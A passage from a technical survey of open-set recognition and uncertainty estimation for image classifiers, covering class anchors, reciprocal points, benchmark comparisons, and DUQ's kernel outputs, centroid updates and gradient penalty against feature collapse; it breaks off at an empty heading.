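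Prototypes also make it simple to add a class. Yang and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 class, averaged its features in the network trained on digits, and used the average as an eleventh prototype. Accuracy on all eleven classes was about 99.2% without retraining. The same procedure could turn a group of rejected inputs into a new known class, although a class that resembled the existing ones would be harder to add.

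The successor for open-set recognition is the convolutional prototype network of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional Prototype Network for Open Set Recognition*. But compact classes do not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs fall outside them. *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* (2021) argues that some open space risk remains, and adds a constraint on where the prototypes may lie. Unfamiliar images tend to activate a network weakly, which puts their features near the origin, so a prototype there would be close to them. Yang and colleagues started all their prototypes at the origin in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

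*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same vector as a class's prototype and as its weights in a linear head. All these vectors have the same fixed length, so the length terms cancel and a softmax over dot products gives the same probabilities as a softmax over squared distances. A center-loss term pulls features toward their class's prototype, and another term pushes each prototype away from the nearest other prototype. The method is designed to resist adversarial changes to images of familiar classes, which is a different test from rejecting unknown classes.

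### Fixed anchors

Miller and colleagues do not let the class points move during training at all, much like the fixed codes of LeNet-5. Their method is called Class Anchor Clustering (CAC). For N known classes, the network outputs N numbers, and the anchor of class i has the value 10 in position i and 0 everywhere else. If d_i is the ordinary, unsquared distance from the output to anchor i, the loss for an input of class y is

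L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss applied to negative distances, so it favours outputs that are closer to the right anchor than to the others. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.1, pulls the output toward the right anchor. Because fixed anchors prevent a complete collapse, Miller and colleagues could also train with the second term alone. On Tiny ImageNet, the second term alone gave an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.717 for the first term alone and 0.772 for both.

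The reject rule combines absolute and relative distance. For each class, it computes

γ_i = d_i (1 − q_i), where q_i = exp(−d_i) / Σ_k exp(−d_k)

and it rejects the input if the smallest γ_i is above a threshold. The table applies the rule to three classes, with anchors at (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10).

| Network output | Distance to the nearest anchor | Smallest γ |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 1), close to an anchor | 1.7 | 0.00006 |
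| (5, 5, 0), halfway between two anchors | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 0), the origin | 10 | 6.7 |
| (30, 0, 0), far beyond an anchor | 20 | 0.0004 |

A threshold of 1 would reject the halfway point and the origin but accept the output at (30, 0, 0). That output is the farthest of the four from any anchor, but it is accepted because the factor 1 − q_i is only about 0.00002 there. Miller and colleagues write that inputs are more likely to be rejected the farther they lie from the class points, but in the direction of an anchor this is true only at very large distances. The difference between the distances to two anchors can never exceed 14.1, the distance between the anchors themselves, so 1 − q_i stops shrinking and γ eventually grows with d_i, passing 1 about 11,000 units out. In practice, the rule mainly rejects outputs that are near no single anchor, including those near the origin, where unfamiliar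 images tend to land.

After training, CAC replaces each class's anchor with the network's average output for the correctly classified training images of that class, to account for small shifts between similar classes.

Keeping the class points fixed helped most on photographs of objects. The table gives AUROCs for networks with learned class points and networks with fixed ones.

| Dataset | Center loss: learned | Center loss: fixed | CAC: learned | CAC: fixed |
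|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.763 | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.772 |

The gains from fixed points are small, and CAC did slightly better with learned points on SVHN's house numbers. With fixed points, though, training took about half as many passes through the data, and AUROC fell more slowly as the number of known classes rose. Learned points also made CAC unstable until Miller and colleagues added an ordinary cross-entropy loss. They attribute the difference to noise in updating the learned points, because images within a class vary widely and, with many classes, each batch contains only a few images of each. The drawback of equally spaced anchors is that a network can't place similar classes closer together than dissimilar ones.

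CAC also did not separate known from unknown images as cleanly as a distance rule needs. Miller and colleagues measured the overlap between the two groups' distances to the nearest class point, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. CAC lowered the overlap from 0.41 to 0.32 on MNIST, but only from 0.98 to 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Reciprocal points

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, reverse the meaning of a class point. Their reciprocal point P_k stands for everything that is not class k. An input belongs to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away:

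p(k | x) = exp(γ‖z − P_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(γ‖z − P_j‖²)

The only change from the prototype formula is the missing minus sign. The ‖z‖² terms cancel again, so the classifier is linear in the features, with weights −2γP_k. By itself, this loss would reward features for moving outward without limit. A second term therefore keeps the squared distance between a training input and its own class's reciprocal point near a learned value R:

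L = −log p(y | x) + λ(‖z − P_y‖² − R_y)²

The reject rule finds the largest distance from the input to any reciprocal point and rejects the input if that distance is too small. It uses absolute distance, but here a large distance means the input is familiar.

For a one-dimensional example, let the reciprocal points of classes A and B be −1 and +1. Training then pushes A's features to around +3 and B's to around −3. An input at 3 has squared distances of 16 and 4 from the two points, so the network assigns it to A with a certainty score of 16. An input at 0 has a score of 1, and a threshold of 9 rejects it. An input at 10 has a score of 121, higher than any training input, so the same threshold accepts it. A prototype at 3 with a distance threshold would reject it.

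The method thus relies on unfamiliar inputs having small features. Chen and colleagues show this pattern by plotting the features of digit networks given other kinds of images. The known classes lie around the edge of the feature space, and most unknown images lie in the middle. The bound on distances keeps the two groups apart. On Air-300, a set of aircraft photographs that they split into 180 known and 120 unknown classes, the method had an AUROC of 0.646 without the second term and 0.831 with it. A softmax network had an AUROC of 0.771, and convolutional prototype learning had 0.791.

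Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, refined the method under the name ARPL. The distance now also includes a dot product, with m the number of features:

d(z, P_k) = ‖z − P_k‖²/m − z · P_k

The second term became max(‖z − P_y‖²/m − R, 0), which penalises only distances above R. They prove that minimising both terms also keeps the training inputs of all other known classes within R of P_k. The theorem does not cover unknown classes, so their place in the middle has only been observed, not proved. The reject rule can also accept an input with very large features, since d grows with ‖z‖².

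An extended version, ARPL+CS, also trains on "confusing samples". A generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real but that lie about equally far from all the reciprocal points, and the classifier learns to treat them as belonging to no class. This helped most with images very different from the known data. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it, the share of SVHN images rejected rose from 53.8% to 79.1%, while the share of the more similar CIFAR-100 images rejected rose only from 47.0% to 48.5%. The softmax baseline rejected about 32% of each.

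### Results on the standard benchmark

Most of these papers use a benchmark that Neal and colleagues set up in 2018. In it, MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 each have six known and four unknown classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet has 20 known and 180 unknown classes. The table gives the published AUROCs, averaged over five random choices of known classes.

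| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OpenMax | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.576 |
| CAC | 0.991 | 0.941 | 0.801 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.760 |
| Reciprocal points (2020) | 0.989 | 0.934 | 0.827 | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.688 |
| ARPL | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.943 | 0.762 |
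| ARPL+CS | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |

The rows come from different experiments, so the rise in AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.68 to 0.91 may not be due entirely to training with class points. Each new paper copied its softmax and OpenMax figures from older results, and figures for the same method can differ widely between papers. For C2AE, a method based on image reconstruction, the 2021 ARPL paper lists an AUROC of 0.895 on CIFAR-10, while Miller and colleagues list 0.711.

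The choice of network also affects performance. When Chen and colleagues trained their 2020 method with a larger network, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet rose from 0.688 to 0.809, a bigger gain than most new loss functions produced.

The ARPL paper also contains evidence that the softmax baseline was too low. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues retrained softmax, convolutional prototype learning and their own methods on the same class splits. They measured the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which is the area under the curve of correct classification rate against false positive rate.

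| Method | OSCR, CIFAR-10 | OSCR, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.838 | 0.608 |
| Convolutional prototype learning | 0.843 | 0.593 |
| Reciprocal points (2020) | 0.852 | 0.532 |
| ARPL | 0.866 | 0.623 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.879 | 0.659 |

OSCR can't be higher than AUROC for the same network and score, because it counts only the accepted known images that the network also labels correctly. The retrained softmax network must therefore have had an AUROC of at least 0.838 on CIFAR-10, far above the 0.677 in the earlier table. Chen and colleagues explain that the older baseline used a hinge loss, which can be hard to optimise, and that they replaced it with cross-entropy. When the methods share a set-up, ARPL leads softmax on CIFAR-10 by 0.03 in OSCR, rather than the earlier 0.22 in AUROC, and convolutional prototype learning is about level with softmax.

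When accepting an unknown object is dangerous, results at a low false positive rate are more relevant than an average over all thresholds. Miller and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 and used part of CIFAR-100 as unknown data. At a false positive rate of 1%, CAC accepted and correctly classified 32.5% of the known images, compared with 23.4% for softmax. At 10%, the figures were 73.8% and 51.4%. CAC therefore still rejected or misclassified about two thirds of the known images at the stricter setting.

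### A better-trained softmax network

Vaze and colleagues asked how much of the published progress a softmax network could match with better training alone. They kept the benchmark's small network and trained it for longer, with stronger image augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. They also scored inputs by the maximum logit, the largest class score before the softmax, instead of the largest softmax probability. For a fair comparison, they retrained ARPL+CS with the same improvements.

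| Method, with improved training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, largest probability | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Softmax, maximum logit | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |

The last two rows differ by only 0.0003 in average AUROC. Training explains most of the rise from the old baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, training raised the AUROC of the largest probability from 0.577 to 0.827, and changing the score added 0.003, but on CIFAR-10 the new score added 0.035.

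The maximum logit helps because it retains the overall level of the scores, which softmax removes. Unfamiliar images tend to have smaller features and therefore smaller scores. Reciprocal points exploit the same regularity, which may be why the two methods perform so similarly. Both can also fail far from the data, where an input to a ReLU network can have a higher maximum logit than any familiar input. The benchmark contains only ordinary images, so it does not test this.

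Vaze and colleagues support their conclusion with a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC, measured across three methods and the standard datasets. Part of that correlation is unsurprising, since both scores are high on MNIST, an easy dataset, and lower on Tiny ImageNet, a hard one. Results on a single dataset are more informative. Among different kinds of networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the correlation was 0.63 for unknown classes chosen to be easy and 0.88 for hard ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99.

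They explain the link through calibration, arguing that a more accurate network's confidence should better match its error rates, and that the network should therefore be less confident about unknown classes. But that match concerns images from known classes and doesn't ensure low confidence on images from classes the network has never seen, so the case for the link depends on the measurements.

The comparison also left open how a head that rejects inputs for being far from a class point would perform under the improved training. In the main comparison, Vaze and colleagues retrained two methods, ARPL+CS and one that learns from generated images of unknown classes, and neither rejects inputs on that basis. They left out CAC, which does, because its published results were below ARPL's, but those results came from the older training set-up.

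They then built a harder test, the Semantic Shift Benchmark. In CIFAR+10, a network trained on four kinds of vehicle may reject a bee because of its background or texture. The new benchmark includes datasets whose classes are all variants of one thing, such as bird species. It grades the difficulty of each unknown class by how many labelled attributes, such as bill shape, the class shares with a known one. The benchmark also includes ImageNet, where it grades difficulty by distance in a tree of word meanings. The table gives AUROCs for easy and hard unknown classes with a 50-layer ResNet.

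| Known classes | Maximum logit: easy | Hard | ARPL: easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.755 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.740 |

The softmax network scored higher on birds and aircraft, and ARPL scored slightly higher on ImageNet. Similarity between classes mattered much more than the number of unknown classes. On ImageNet, moving from easy to hard unknown classes lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006.

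## DUQ's kernel outputs and moving-average centroids

Unlike most of the open-set methods, DUQ keeps the Gaussian kernel. It trains the feature extractor with gradient descent but updates the centroids with a moving average. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say this update and a new loss function let radial basis function networks match the accuracy of softmax models.

### From features to a kernel value

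The feature extractor turns an input x into d features, f(x). For each class c, DUQ multiplies these features by a learned matrix W_c with n rows and d columns, which gives n projected features. It then compares them with the class's centroid e_c, also a list of n numbers:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

The highest kernel value again gives both the predicted class and the certainty score.

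Dividing by n turns the squared distance into an average per dimension, so the same length scale σ can work for centroids with few or many dimensions. The code in van Amersfoort (2020), *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)*, uses σ = 0.1 and, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, centroids with 512 dimensions. If each projected feature differs from the centroid by 0.1, the mean squared distance is 0.01 and the kernel value is 0.61. Without the division, the squared distance would be 5.12 and the kernel value would be exp(−256), which is effectively zero.

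The table gives kernel values for σ = 0.1. Its last two columns are the contributions to the training loss, explained below.

| Mean squared distance per dimension | Kernel value | Loss if this is the right class | Loss if this is a wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.04 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.01 |

For Fashion-MNIST, the code compares six values of the length scale σ, from 0.05 to 1, and selects the one with the highest validation accuracy, with the gradient penalty switched off. σ is therefore tuned for classifying familiar inputs rather than rejecting unfamiliar ones.

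### A matrix for each class

A separate matrix for each class lets DUQ use a feature for one class and ignore it for another. Suppose a network uses two features, shape and redness, to recognise cars and stop signs. Cars have a shape value of 1 and any redness from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Stop signs are always red. If DUQ compared the features directly with the centroids, a fully red car would differ from the car centroid by 0.5 in redness. The mean squared distance would be 0.125 and the kernel value only 0.002. A car matrix with zero weight on redness raises the kernel value to 1, and the stop-sign matrix can still use redness. With one shared matrix, the network would have to either keep redness, which would place many cars far from their centroid, or drop it and lose the ability to reject blue stop signs.

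The centroid is an average of projected features. If the network is held fixed, it is therefore W_c times the average feature vector μ_c of the class, and the mean squared distance becomes

(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ (W_cᵀW_c / n) (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the same kind of learned distance as in LGMLVQ.

The matrices are convenient but not essential, since a deep feature extractor could learn features that already form a tight cluster for each class. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) uses a DUQ-style detector without them, comparing features directly with centroids. Leaving them out also saves many parameters when there are many classes. Another drawback of the matrices, as with GMLVQ, is that a feature given zero weight cannot lead to a rejection. If the car matrix gives redness zero weight, an input shaped like a car gets a car kernel value of 1 even if its redness is 50.

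### A yes-or-no question for each class

Let y_c be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss for one input is

L = −Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

This is binary cross-entropy applied to each class separately, also known as a one-versus-rest loss. For kernel values of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, with the first class correct, it is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.66. (The code divides by the number of classes as well, which changes the weight of the loss relative to the gradient penalty.)

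For the correct class, −log K_c equals the mean squared distance divided by 2σ², so minimizing it pulls the projected features toward the centroid, as center loss does. For a wrong class, minimizing −log(1 − K_c) pushes the features away from the centroid, with a force that is strong nearby and fades quickly with distance.

Each term of the one-versus-rest loss contains the kernel value of a single class, so raising one class's score doesn't require lowering another's, and all the scores can be low together. The loss also makes absolute distance matter during training. For example, an input might have a kernel value of 0.011 for its own class and 0.00001 for the only other class. Dividing by the sum of the two values would give the correct class a probability of 0.999 and a cross-entropy loss of about 0.001, so training would barely move the input's feature vector. The one-versus-rest loss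 is 4.5, so training pulls the feature vector toward its class centroid.

The loss allows low scores for every class but doesn't train the model to produce them, because every training input has one correct class whose target is 1. An unfamiliar input gets low scores for every class when its features land far from all the centroids, and nothing in the loss makes this happen.

### One training step

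In van Amersfoort's code, a training step uses a batch of 128 images. The network computes their kernel values and the loss, to which the code adds a gradient penalty on how the kernel values respond to changes in the image. Gradient descent then updates the feature extractor and the matrices but not the centroids. The updated network processes the same images again, and the code uses the new projected features to update the centroids. Batch normalisation uses its fixed test-time statistics in this second pass, so these features differ slightly from those used to compute the loss.

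For each class, the update keeps a running count N_c and a running sum m_c. If the batch contains n_c images of class c, then

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)n_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σ_{i in class c} W_c f(x_i)

e_c ← m_c / N_c

where γ is slightly below 1.

Suppose the centroid has one dimension, γ is 0.99, the count is 12 and the sum is 6, so the centroid is at 0.5. The next batch has 20 images of the class, and their projected features average 1. The new count is 11.88 + 0.20 = 12.08, the new sum is 5.94 + 0.20 = 6.14, and the centroid moves to 0.508. With 12 images instead of 20, the centroid would move only to 0.505, so a batch with more images of a class has more influence on that class's centroid.

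If the batch contains no images of the class, the count falls to 11.88 and the sum to 5.94. Both shrink by the same factor, so their ratio, the centroid, stays at 0.5. If the code tracked only the sum and divided it by a constant 12, the centroid would fall to 0.495 and keep shrinking toward zero with each further batch that lacked the class.

Because the count shrinks while a class is absent, the centroid moves further when the class returns. After 100 batches without the class, the count is 4.4, and a batch with 20 images averaging 1 moves the centroid to 0.522 instead of 0.508. The larger move is sensible because the stored centroid is out of date by then. The gradient steps in between have changed the feature extractor and may have changed W_c, so images of the class no longer project to the same place.

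With batches of 128, a given class is missing from about one batch in 700,000 if there are ten equally common classes, and from 88% of batches if there are 1,000. The code for a toy problem with two classes stops the count from falling below 1. If a class were absent long enough to reach that floor, its sum would keep shrinking while its count stayed at 1, and its centroid would move toward zero. This practically never happens with two classes and batches of 64.

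For CIFAR-10, γ is 0.999, and the centroids start at small random values with a count of 13, close to the average of 12.8 images per class in a batch. The random starting point makes up about 68% of each centroid after one pass through the 50,000 training images (390 batches), and about 2% after ten passes. Early in training, the centroids are therefore much like LeNet-5's fixed codes, and the features have to move more than the centroids do.

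### Vector-quantized autoencoders

The moving-average update comes from the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* to compress data into a grid of codes. An encoder turns an image into a set of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes, and a decoder reconstructs the image from those entries. In one experiment, the model compressed a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid, with one of 512 codes at each position.

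The codes must follow the encoder's outputs, so one term of the loss is the squared distance between each output z and its nearest code e. This term updates only the code. For a fixed set of outputs, the code that minimizes it is their average. A small batch gives only a rough estimate of that average, so the paper's appendix proposes keeping running counts and sums, using the same three formulas as above. It recommends γ = 0.99, though the paper's experiments updated the codes by gradient descent instead.

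*Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen* (2023) describes the rule as a variant of k-means that works on small batches. DUQ's version is simpler in that the label decides which centroid an input updates, so every class keeps its centroid in use. K-means and the VQ-VAE instead assign each vector to the nearest point, so a badly placed point may receive no vectors and never move.

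*Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) shows how little separates the running average from gradient descent. If the count is always 1, the update is

e ← γe + (1 − γ)z

which is exactly a gradient step on ‖z − e‖² with a learning rate of (1 − γ)/2. When the count varies, the learning rate rises for codes that are more common in the batch than usual and falls for the others. The same paper concludes that the running average does not solve the problems of poor starting positions and of an encoder that keeps changing. DUQ's centroids also have to follow a changing network, which is one source of the instability discussed later.

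### The class mean does not minimise DUQ's loss

Van Amersfoort and colleagues state, citing the VQ-VAE paper, that if the network is held fixed, the update leads to the centroid that minimises the loss. With γ = 0.999, the running average covers roughly the last 1,000 batches, or 2.6 passes through CIFAR-10, so for a fixed network it settles close to the class mean. That mean is optimal in the VQ-VAE because the term that moves the codes only pulls them towards the encoder outputs assigned to them. DUQ's loss also pushes inputs and the centroids of other classes apart, so the class mean may not minimise it.

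To find the best centroid e for class c, write z_i for the projected features W_c f(x_i) of every training input, including inputs from other classes, and K_i for their kernel values. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives

Σ_{i in c} (z_i − e) = Σ_{i not in c} [K_i / (1 − K_i)] (z_i − e)

At the class mean, the left side is zero but the right side usually isn't, because each nearby input from another class pushes the centroid away.

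In a one-dimensional example with σ = 0.1, class c has inputs at −0.05 and 0.05, so its mean is 0, and another class has one input.

| Position of the other input | Its kernel value with the centroid at 0 | Best centroid | Loss at the mean | Loss at the best centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0003 | −0.00007 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.012 | 0.395 | 0.376 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | −0.041 | 1.18 | 0.88 |

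The claim is accurate enough when the classes are well separated but wrong when they overlap. Pushes from other classes on different sides can also cancel, so the error depends on how those classes are arranged.

The worst case is two equally common classes whose inputs all have the same features. Each class mean then equals those features, so every kernel value is 1 and the loss is infinite, because −log(1 − K) grows without limit as K approaches 1. The loss would be lowest if the centroids were 1.18σ from the features, where the kernel value is 0.5. But the moving-average update keeps returning each centroid to its class mean, so the network can reduce the loss only by spreading the inputs' features around that mean.

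The class mean is still a reasonable choice because it stays among the inputs of its class, as a distance threshold requires. Repulsion in LVQ2.1, by contrast, could drive prototypes out of the data. The repulsion in DUQ's loss affects the centroids indirectly, by moving the features that they average. But the moving-average update is a design decision, and the VQ-VAE argument does not show that it minimizes DUQ's own loss.

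### Two kinds of uncertainty in one score

The loss also determines how DUQ treats an ambiguous input. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, note that the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest only when the kernel values equal the true probabilities. If half of the inputs of some kind carry label A and half carry label B, the ideal kernel value is 0.5 for both classes.

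A kernel value of 0.5 requires a distance of 1.18σ, again measured per dimension. In the simplest case, where both classes use the same matrix, an input can be that close to both centroids only if they are at most 2.36σ apart. Suppose they are 4σ apart and the ambiguous input lies halfway between them. Its kernel values are 0.14 and its expected loss is 2.15, compared with 1.39 at the ideal values, so bringing the two classes closer would reduce its loss. This mechanism underlies van Amersfoort and colleagues' argument that overlapping classes end up with nearby centroids. Moving the centroids closer also raises the loss on unambiguous inputs. When they are 2.36σ apart, an input exactly on A's centroid has a kernel value of 0.06 for B, which adds 0.06 to its loss.

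Because each class has its own matrix, each centroid belongs to its own projected space, and two centroids are "close together" if the same features project near both. For example, if there is a single feature, W_A is 1, W_B is 2, and the centroids are at 1 and 2, then an input with feature value 1 lands exactly on both centroids, even though the centroids have different values.

A reader of the certainty score sees only the highest kernel value. The table shows three inputs to a two-class DUQ model.

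| Input | K for A | K for B | Certainty score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear example of A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ambiguous between A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar, somewhat near A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

An ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one can have the same certainty score, as in the three-centroid example, so a threshold of 0.6 rejects both without showing whether an input was ambiguous or unfamiliar.

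The sum in the last column separates the two. Each input has exactly one true class, so ideal kernel values on familiar data add up to 1, and a much lower sum suggests that the input is unfamiliar. DUQ does not use this sum, and it would not be reliable, because a trained network only approximates the ideal values. Also, where two centroids are close together, an unfamiliar input near one will probably be near the other too and get the same pair of scores as an ambiguous input.

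Valdenegro-Toro lists DUQ among the methods for epistemic uncertainty, while Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), whose software package *probly* includes DUQ, treat its score as total uncertainty and do not split it into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The second description fits the loss better, since training on ambiguous labels lowers the score just as distance from the centroids does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves say that DUQ captures both kinds.

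Mukhoti and colleagues' deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) avoids the mixture by keeping feature density and softmax entropy as separate scores. Two scores do not necessarily measure different things, though. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a standard formula that splits the uncertainty of ensembles and similar methods into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods, so they ranked images in much the same order. Scores from separate sources overlapped less. The scores of a detector based on distances to class means had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network, and were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image.

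## The two-sided gradient penalty and feature collapse

DUQ's loss does not keep unfamiliar inputs away from the centroids, so feature collapse can give those inputs kernel values near 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a gradient penalty to the loss, which keeps the kernel values sensitive to changes in the input. The penalty clearly improved rejection of unfamiliar images on one pair of datasets but barely changed it on another.

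### A feature that does not affect the label

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate feature collapse with two input features, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a few random flips. The best classifier ignores x₂, so a feature extractor can discard it without losing accuracy. If the extractor maps every input with a positive x₁ to one point, that point becomes the centroid, and the input (1, 1000) gets a kernel value of 1 even though its x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from the mean. No class can use x₂ because the extractor drops it before the head, whereas in the earlier example of cars and stop signs, only one class's matrix dropped redness and the other class could still use it.

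The training data isn't enough to determine whether a classifier should reject (1, 1000), because the answer depends on what x₂ measures. An extreme value matters if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the classifier should ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. Keeping x₂ in the features also has the drawback that the network must represent variation irrelevant to the label.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an idealised training process always discards such features. This process minimises the difference between the information that the features keep about the input and a multiple of the information they keep about the label. Information unrelated to the label increases the first quantity but not the second, so the features that minimise the difference contain none of it. The theorem applies to whatever all the training images have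 in common, such as being X-rays. Ordinary training does not minimise this difference exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that the loss of information may be partial.

Their experiments are consistent with a partial loss of information. They fine-tuned a ResNet on datasets from a single domain, such as medical or satellite images, and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The fine-tuned ResNet accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of images from unfamiliar classes in the same domain. When they used distances in the features of a general pretrained network, without fine-tuning, those rates were 0.9% and 79.7%. They therefore use the pretrained features to check the domain and the fine-tuned features to check the class.

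*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the collapse with a network trained to separate two Gaussian clouds in a plane. Features computed for a grid of other points showed that the network had mapped the whole plane onto a line and placed a point far from both clouds among the features of one class.

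### One-sided and two-sided penalties

A function f is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs x and y,

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

The upper bound makes the function smooth, so a small change in the input cannot move the features far. Only the lower bound rules out feature collapse, because it makes the function sensitive enough that different inputs cannot share the same features.

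Both penalties in the DUQ paper use the gradient of the sum of all kernel values with respect to the input. Writing g for the length of that gradient, they are

one-sided: λ max(0, g² − 1)

two-sided: λ (g² − 1)²

where λ is the weight of the penalty in the loss. During training, DUQ computes the penalty at each training input.

| Gradient length g | One-sided penalty, λ = 1 | Two-sided penalty, λ = 1 |
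|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant output) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |

A constant function has a gradient of zero everywhere, so it satisfies every upper Lipschitz bound. The one-sided penalty therefore does not discourage it, whereas the two-sided penalty equals λ at every training input.

### The gradient of a kernel value

Write r_c = W_c f(x) − e_c for the difference between the projected features and the centroid, and J for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. The kernel value is exp(−‖r_c‖²/2nσ²), and the gradient of ‖r_c‖² is 2JᵀW_cᵀr_c, so the chain rule gives

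∇K_c = −(K_c / nσ²) Jᵀ W_cᵀ r_c

At the centroid, r_c is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the features are. The classification loss for the correct class is also lowest there. If the other centroids are far away and contribute almost nothing to the sum, the two-sided penalty at that point is λ, and reducing it means moving the features away from where the classification loss is lowest.

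In a one-dimensional example, a class has two training inputs, −1 and 1, and the only feature is ax. The centroid is the average of the two inputs' features, 0, and there is no projection. Each input's feature is u = |a|/σ length scales from the centroid. The classification loss is u²/2, and the gradient length is u² exp(−u²/2). The features collapse completely when u = 0.

| Distance u | Kernel value | Classification loss | Gradient length | Total loss, λ = 0.5 | Total loss, λ = 1 |
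|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 1.34 |

With λ = 0.5, the total loss is lowest at complete collapse. With λ = 1, it is lowest near u = 1, where the two inputs keep different features but their kernel values fall to about 0.6. Collapse remains a local minimum even then, and gradient descent returns to it from any u below about 0.4. The gradient length never reaches 1 in this example, so the one-sided penalty is always zero and leaves collapse as the best solution. (These values of λ do not carry over to DUQ's experiments, which use many more dimensions and a different scaling of the loss.)

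### Directions that the penalty leaves free

Small moves of the input at right angles to the gradient barely change the sum of kernel values, and the penalty does not require them to. In the example with two features, the kernel values can depend on x₁ alone, with a gradient of length 1 along x₁. The two-sided penalty is then zero, even though (1, 1000) still gets the same features as (1, 0). For a CIFAR-10 image, the penalty constrains only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space.

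Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the two-sided penalty speculative and rely on experiments to justify its use. They write that feature collapse still seems mathematically possible and that more work is needed to explain why the penalty appears to encourage sensitivity.

The penalty acts only on slopes at the training inputs. A feature that rises and falls like a wave can have a slope of 1 at two inputs that are far apart and still take the same value at both.

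Most image networks cannot satisfy the lower bound for every pair of images, because they map each image to fewer numbers than it contains. ResNet-18, for example, maps 3,072 input values to 512 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same output. At best, a network can keep apart the features of the kinds of images it is likely to receive.

### Effect on rejection and accuracy

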